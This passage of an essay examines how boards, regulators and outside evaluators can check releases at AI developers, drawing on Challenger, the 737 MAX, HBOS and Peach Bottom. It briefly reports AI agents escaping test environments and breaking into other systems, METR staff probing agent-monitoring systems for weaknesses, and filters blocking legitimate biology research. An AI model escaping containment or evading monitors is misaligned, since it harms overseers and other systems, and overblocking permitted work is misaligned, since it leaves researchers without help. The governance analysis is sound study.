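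It is also hard to know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. The licensee was already selling in the territories and might have continued for years. The safety researchers who left OpenAI might have left anyway. There is better evidence that both boards announced decisions without securing the means to carry them out. The factory dispute suggests that such directors can still influence an owner when they object to a specific plan and the owner can give way without great expense.

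### Peach Bottom: when a regulator did stop work

On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. There had been no accident. One reactor was already shut for refuelling, and the order closed the other. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant and had real authority over its daily work, but the company's licence let the NRC take that authority away.

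The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, had no such power. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how its inspectors criticised Peach Bottom for years without getting the managers to change much. After the shutdown, the Institute judged that the company's recovery plan blamed operators too much and senior management too little. Early in 1988 its president, Zack Pate, took this criticism to the company's directors. The company's chairman and its president soon left, and the plant did not restart until 1989, under new management.

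Other utilities had good reason to press Philadelphia Electric, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. That gives competitors an interest in one another's safety, which the race argument leaves out. However, the Institute's criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. The company was then losing money every day and needed to convince outsiders that it had changed, so its directors had to listen.

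The NRC also had an unusually clear case. Operators obviously should be awake, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to interpret grease marks from a handful of flights. The NRC's check worked, but the order came only after the bad habits had become established.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who could stop it | Who in effect decided | How they came to decide | What the official findings were |
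|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Senior NASA officials | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | They settled the dispute below the top level | NASA's decision process was flawed, and Thiokol gave way to a customer |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The FAA; Boeing's board and executives | Boeing's programme managers, then FAA managers after the first crash | Boeing staff did much of the FAA's work, and sales promises discouraged new training | Boeing withheld information and the FAA oversaw it poorly |
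| HBOS, 2001–08 | The board and the regulator | The chief executive and heads of lending | Risk staff lacked status and independence | Leaders pursued reckless growth, and the board failed to control it |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–26 | Independent directors, on the brand and mission | Unilever, then Magnum | The owner controlled staff, money and the bylaws | The directors cannot sue for the company; their removal is still in dispute |
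| Peach Bottom, 1987 | The NRC | The NRC | It issued a direct order, and the industry then pressed for new management | Managers as well as operators were at fault |

Only some of the people with the formal right to decide lacked information. Moore and Aldrich did, and so, according to the shareholders, did Boeing's directors. Better reports would probably have helped them. They probably would not have helped much in the other two cases, because the FAA already had an estimate of further crashes and Ben & Jerry's directors knew exactly what they wanted to prevent.

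### How far these cases apply to AI developers

Inquiries study disasters, so they seldom count the warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose managers make 1,000 launch decisions and overrule a warning in 100 of them. Four of those 100 end in disaster, and so does one of the other 900. An investigator would find an ignored warning before four of the five disasters, which looks damning. But a manager who expected no disaster after a warning would have been right 96 times out of 100.

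The manager could still have been wrong to go ahead. In this example a warning raises the chance of disaster from about 0.1% to 4%, so waiting makes sense if a disaster would be more than 25 times as bad as a delay that prevents it. Losing a shuttle with seven people on board clearly would be. The inquiries can therefore be right that people should have waited, even when they make the danger look more obvious than it was.

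Hindsight also affects the witnesses. Lucas said he would have taken a different view of Challenger if he had known what he later heard at the hearings. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five had held. Thiokol's evidence about the cold was mixed, since hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineers had good reasons to wait, but the proof Marshall demanded did not exist.

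These industries also had standards that people could appeal to. NASA had written launch criteria, airliners needed certification, banks had capital rules, and nuclear plants needed a licence to run. An AI developer mostly writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Normalisation of deviance may therefore be harder to notice there, because a change that would have needed a waiver at NASA could appear in the next version of the safety framework. Outside bodies have less to measure the company against, and directors have no settled standard for how much testing is enough.

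The lack of regulation only partly explains the gap between formal authority and actual decision-making at AI companies. Boeing and HBOS both had regulators with legal powers and experienced staff, and NASA was itself a government agency with detailed procedures. The regulators knew less than the companies, relied on their cooperation or concentrated on the wrong thing. Those problems are likely to be at least as serious with AI, where models change every few months and even the developers have trouble finding out what their models can do.

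AI developers have an advantage over NASA, since they can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, whereas nobody could recall Challenger after liftoff. This makes some mistakes much less harmful, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo serious damage it has already done.

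## What makes a formal right to say no usable?

A right to say no is of little use to someone who is badly informed or won't accept the consequences of using it. NASA's senior officials could have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody had told them about the engineers' objections. The FAA had a written estimate of the danger from the 737 MAX and still let it fly for months. Most proposals for strengthening these rights at AI developers deal with only one of the two problems.

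### Approval before a release or reversal afterwards

OpenAI's directors can reverse a release, whereas Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in advance any release that management justifies largely by marginal risk. The difference matters most when directors are unsure. Suppose two members of a five-person committee favour a release, two oppose it, and the fifth can't tell from the report whether it is safe. If the fifth member abstains, the release is blocked under a rule that requires three votes to approve it, but goes ahead under a rule that requires three votes to stop it. Requiring approval in advance therefore gives directors more real authority, because management has to give the doubtful member a reason to vote yes.

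American drug law changed in this way in 1962. Until then, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer then withdrew its application. Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to wait for the agency's approval, so that keeping an unsafe drug off the market no longer depended on a reviewer's persistence.

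The main objection to requiring advance approval is delay. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, but some patients almost certainly waited longer for useful medicines. AI models also arrive much faster than drugs, and a board that had to approve each of Google's four Gemini 4 releases in the autumn of 2026 would probably soon have approved them out of habit. Advance approval makes more sense for a short list of decisions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights or giving staff the first model to reach a new danger level. For a small update to a model on the company's own computers, the right to reverse the decision afterwards is usually enough.

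A right to say no also depends on who can change the rule that grants it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls Anthropic's policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can rewrite it at any time. The trustees' vote on marginal-risk releases is part of that policy. The board can amend the policy after merely consulting the trustees, so it could remove their vote without their consent. A veto in the company's charter would be harder to remove.

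Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants companies to settle before a dispute starts who can impose a pause, on what evidence, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. This would do little to stop a determined chief executive, but it would leave evidence of who decided, which OpenAI's statements, written as "we", do not provide.

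### Information that does not pass through the chief executive

Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) points out that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew what was wrong long before outsiders did. He thinks Anthropic's Trust can shield directors from the stock market but cannot replace monitoring. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it does not monitor every use of its models and may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

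Internal auditors can give directors information that executives would rather withhold. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, began examining odd accounting entries. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan and WorldCom had disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The false entries had gone on for more than a year before anyone used this route.

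Congress made such a route compulsory for accounting that same year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to hire the outside auditor and to have a way for staff to complain anonymously about accounting. Anthropic has had to comply since its listing, but the rule does not cover model safety. Its directors therefore have a protected way to learn of doubtful revenue figures, but not necessarily of doubtful test results.

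After the financial crisis, European banking law went further by requiring that a bank's head of risk have direct access to the board and that managers get the board's approval before removing that person. An AI developer could give its head of safety the same protection, which the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lack because the chief executive appoints them. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that American banks whose risk officers had more status and independence before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the officers' status and independence may explain only part of the difference.

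Staff also need protection when they go outside the normal channels. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

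A direct line to the board can also carry bad information. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman, the chief executive, directly to OpenAI's outside directors, but he had not checked the stories in it, and the directors had no investigators of their own to do so. A reporting line is much more useful if the board also has an internal audit team or outside lawyers who can check what it hears.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

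On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six people from METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

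The terms have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. They had only the company's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

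For its November study of research speed, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the study's findings depended on them. METR used this right to complain that it could not show most of its best evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

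Anthropic keeps tighter control over other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on its access.

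Outside review has already changed what Anthropic publishes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the February risk report and sent more than two dozen questions. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review that took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updates* reports that its staff also spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and did the same at OpenAI in October with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both times they found new weaknesses. So far, no embedded evaluator is publicly known to have changed a release date.

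SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic published the terms a month later, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism, though Anthropic could presumably still end the arrangement.

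Money is less of a problem for METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's goodwill. But it would also lose access to Anthropic's models, which matters more to an evaluator than money.

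Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank can't send its examiners home, but even their legal power doesn't guarantee that it will fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, roughly three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had identified the weaknesses but hadn't made the bank correct them in time. Embedded evaluators can keep the board better informed, but someone with the power to stop a release still has to act on their reports.

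Giving outsiders employee-level access also creates a security risk, because each outsider gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to similar checks. Besides the outside assessment and the board committee, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists two internal controls: each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

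The companies agreed to more detailed deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. None of these deadlines had passed as of 5 December.

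President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies for policing themselves. The agreement does not appear to be legally binding, and the new federal task force on AI has no announced role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of a government that has already taken one rival's models offline.

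The accord could still shift some real authority to directors, because the auditor's reports reach them without passing through management. But at SpaceX and Meta, where Musk and Zuckerberg choose the board, a committee member may learn a lot and have little power to act on it.

The companies also choose their own auditors, and a large experiment suggests that this is a serious weakness. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit on airborne particles, when about 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced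 their pollution. The two-year experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator, set up a business group in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude, so it earns money when Claude does well. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that Claude is probably a modest part of its income, but a board committee would have good reason to ask whether it is independent enough.

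Assigning auditors at random would be hard because few candidates are qualified and the companies' secrets are so valuable. A more modest change would be to let the board committee choose, pay and dismiss the auditor, as audit committees already do for financial audits. That would help most at companies where management doesn't also choose the committee.

### Surviving a threat to leave

With better information, OpenAI's directors would have known in 2023 that their staff would revolt, but that knowledge would not have prevented the revolt. The directors also needed money, a successor and a way to protect employees from large financial losses.

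Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, promises to customers and effects on pay. In the year to September 2027, 90 days of computing would cost Anthropic about $17 billion. The cash it held before its listing could cover that about seven times, even with no revenue. Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. A board that knew this could dismiss a claim in early 2027 that the company cannot afford to wait. From October 2027, 90 days of computing would cost about $29 billion on average, so the board would need a larger reserve, and investors may object to leaving that much money idle.

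Preparing a successor is an easier way to make a board's power to dismiss the chief executive usable. OpenAI's directors appointed Mira Murati without finding out whether she would publicly defend their decision. The New York Stock Exchange expects listed companies to have a policy for replacing the chief executive in an emergency, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, has no equivalent rule. If a board reviews an emergency plan every year, talking to a possible successor is routine and doesn't look like a plot. But the successor will usually be a senior executive who works for the chief executive and may share their views. A plan also does little if staff are loyal to the dismissed chief executive.

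The 2023 share sale gave OpenAI's employees a financial reason to want Altman back at once. A company can reduce this pressure by letting employees sell shares on fixed dates, regardless of who is in charge or whether a model is late. Anthropic's listing partly does this, since its staff no longer depend on one investor to buy their shares, but the price could still fall if the company held back a model. European banking rules offer a narrower remedy by requiring banks to pay risk staff independently of the results of the business they check. An AI developer could likewise not pay launch bonuses to the people who test its models.

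These measures don't stop a rival from offering everyone a job, as Microsoft did. California makes almost all non-compete agreements void, and trapping researchers in a company they distrust would be poor safety policy. The measures probably give a board a few more days before it has to give in, which could be enough time for it to explain itself.

### Staff on the board

Employees at an AI developer often know more about a model than its directors do. The Brookings essay on researchers' bargaining power suggests that employees press for an elected representative on the board, or for a works council that executives must consult. An employee on the board would bring information that management had not filtered and could object before the company announced a launch date.

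Germany has the longest experience with staff on company boards. They hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the usual objection that staff directors slow companies down, using a 1994 reform that freed new, smaller stock corporations from having to give staff a third of the seats. Companies that still had staff directors invested no less than the others, and if anything had more capital. The essay also argues that sharing power can make a company quicker, but offers less evidence for this.

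It is much less clear that staff directors make a company safer. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company rigged its diesel emissions tests, and this did not expose the cheating. Staff directors answer to colleagues who may want high share prices and fast launches. By the Monday after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, an elected staff director would almost certainly have opposed the removal. On the Thursday before it, the same director might have warned the others that most employees would follow Altman, which WilmerHale found the directors had not foreseen.

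### What the law now requires

Three American states and the European Union have turned some of these remedies into legal duties. The table gives their status on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Status | Governance | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Within 15 days | None required |
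| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Published safety framework | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Required | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |

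SB 53 does the most to change what directors hear. It requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, and to send those reports to directors and officers at least once a quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. But OpenAI ran the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o in about a week, so a concern raised during testing could easily reach directors after the release.

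The law also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. If a chief executive wants to skip a test that the framework requires, a director can say that doing so would break state law. This requirement should also strengthen the Caremark duty, which gives shareholders little help where a company has no safety rules to break. However, the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

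Companies also have a reason to promise less when their promises are legally binding. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet the new laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. So a director who wants to rely on the law may have to use the weaker document.

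The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at the same pace.

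The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, while none of the three state laws lets a regulator restrict a release. Brookings reports that the EU has deferred its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, but the deferral does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the investigations would probably also test how far the Commission's powers extend inside a developer.

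In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. The order also told officials to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws they consider onerous. Trump has since ruled out federal regulation of AI. Congress could also override the states, and a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of their laws. Calvin objected that the draft also seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied that he had publicly called in June for a government power to block releases and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

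### What stronger vetoes could cost

Someone with the power to stop a model can misuse that power. In June 2026, the American government's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline over a flaw that Amazon, one of Anthropic's competitors, had reportedly pointed out. The government may have been right, but the episode gives rivals a reason to report each other's faults to whoever holds the veto, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reports are sincere.

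Caution also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic blocks many biology questions to keep its models from helping anyone make a weapon. Amodei admits that the filters stop so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser limits. A safety committee with a veto might make the same trade-off for whole models, and its members would hear far more about harms they had failed to prevent than about medicines they had delayed.

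Amodei argues more broadly that a company influences the rest of the industry much more if it is at the frontier. If only one developer accepted a strong veto, it might fall behind, and then nobody would copy its safeguards. This objection to a veto is much weaker against a law that covers every large developer. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the remark better.

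A stronger veto also gives more power to people nobody elected. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's reliance on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees serve one-year terms, which helps a little, but they choose their own successors.

Few outsiders can hold the trustees to the terms of the Trust. Sharma explains that under the trust agreement Anthropic filed with its October prospectus, outside shareholders can enforce those terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, that could take as much as $140 billion of shares, whereas $2 million of shares is enough to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. The high threshold protects trustees from investors who want to harass them into approving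 a release. It also means that if the trustees neglected their job, almost no one except the trustees themselves, the company and the founders could sue.
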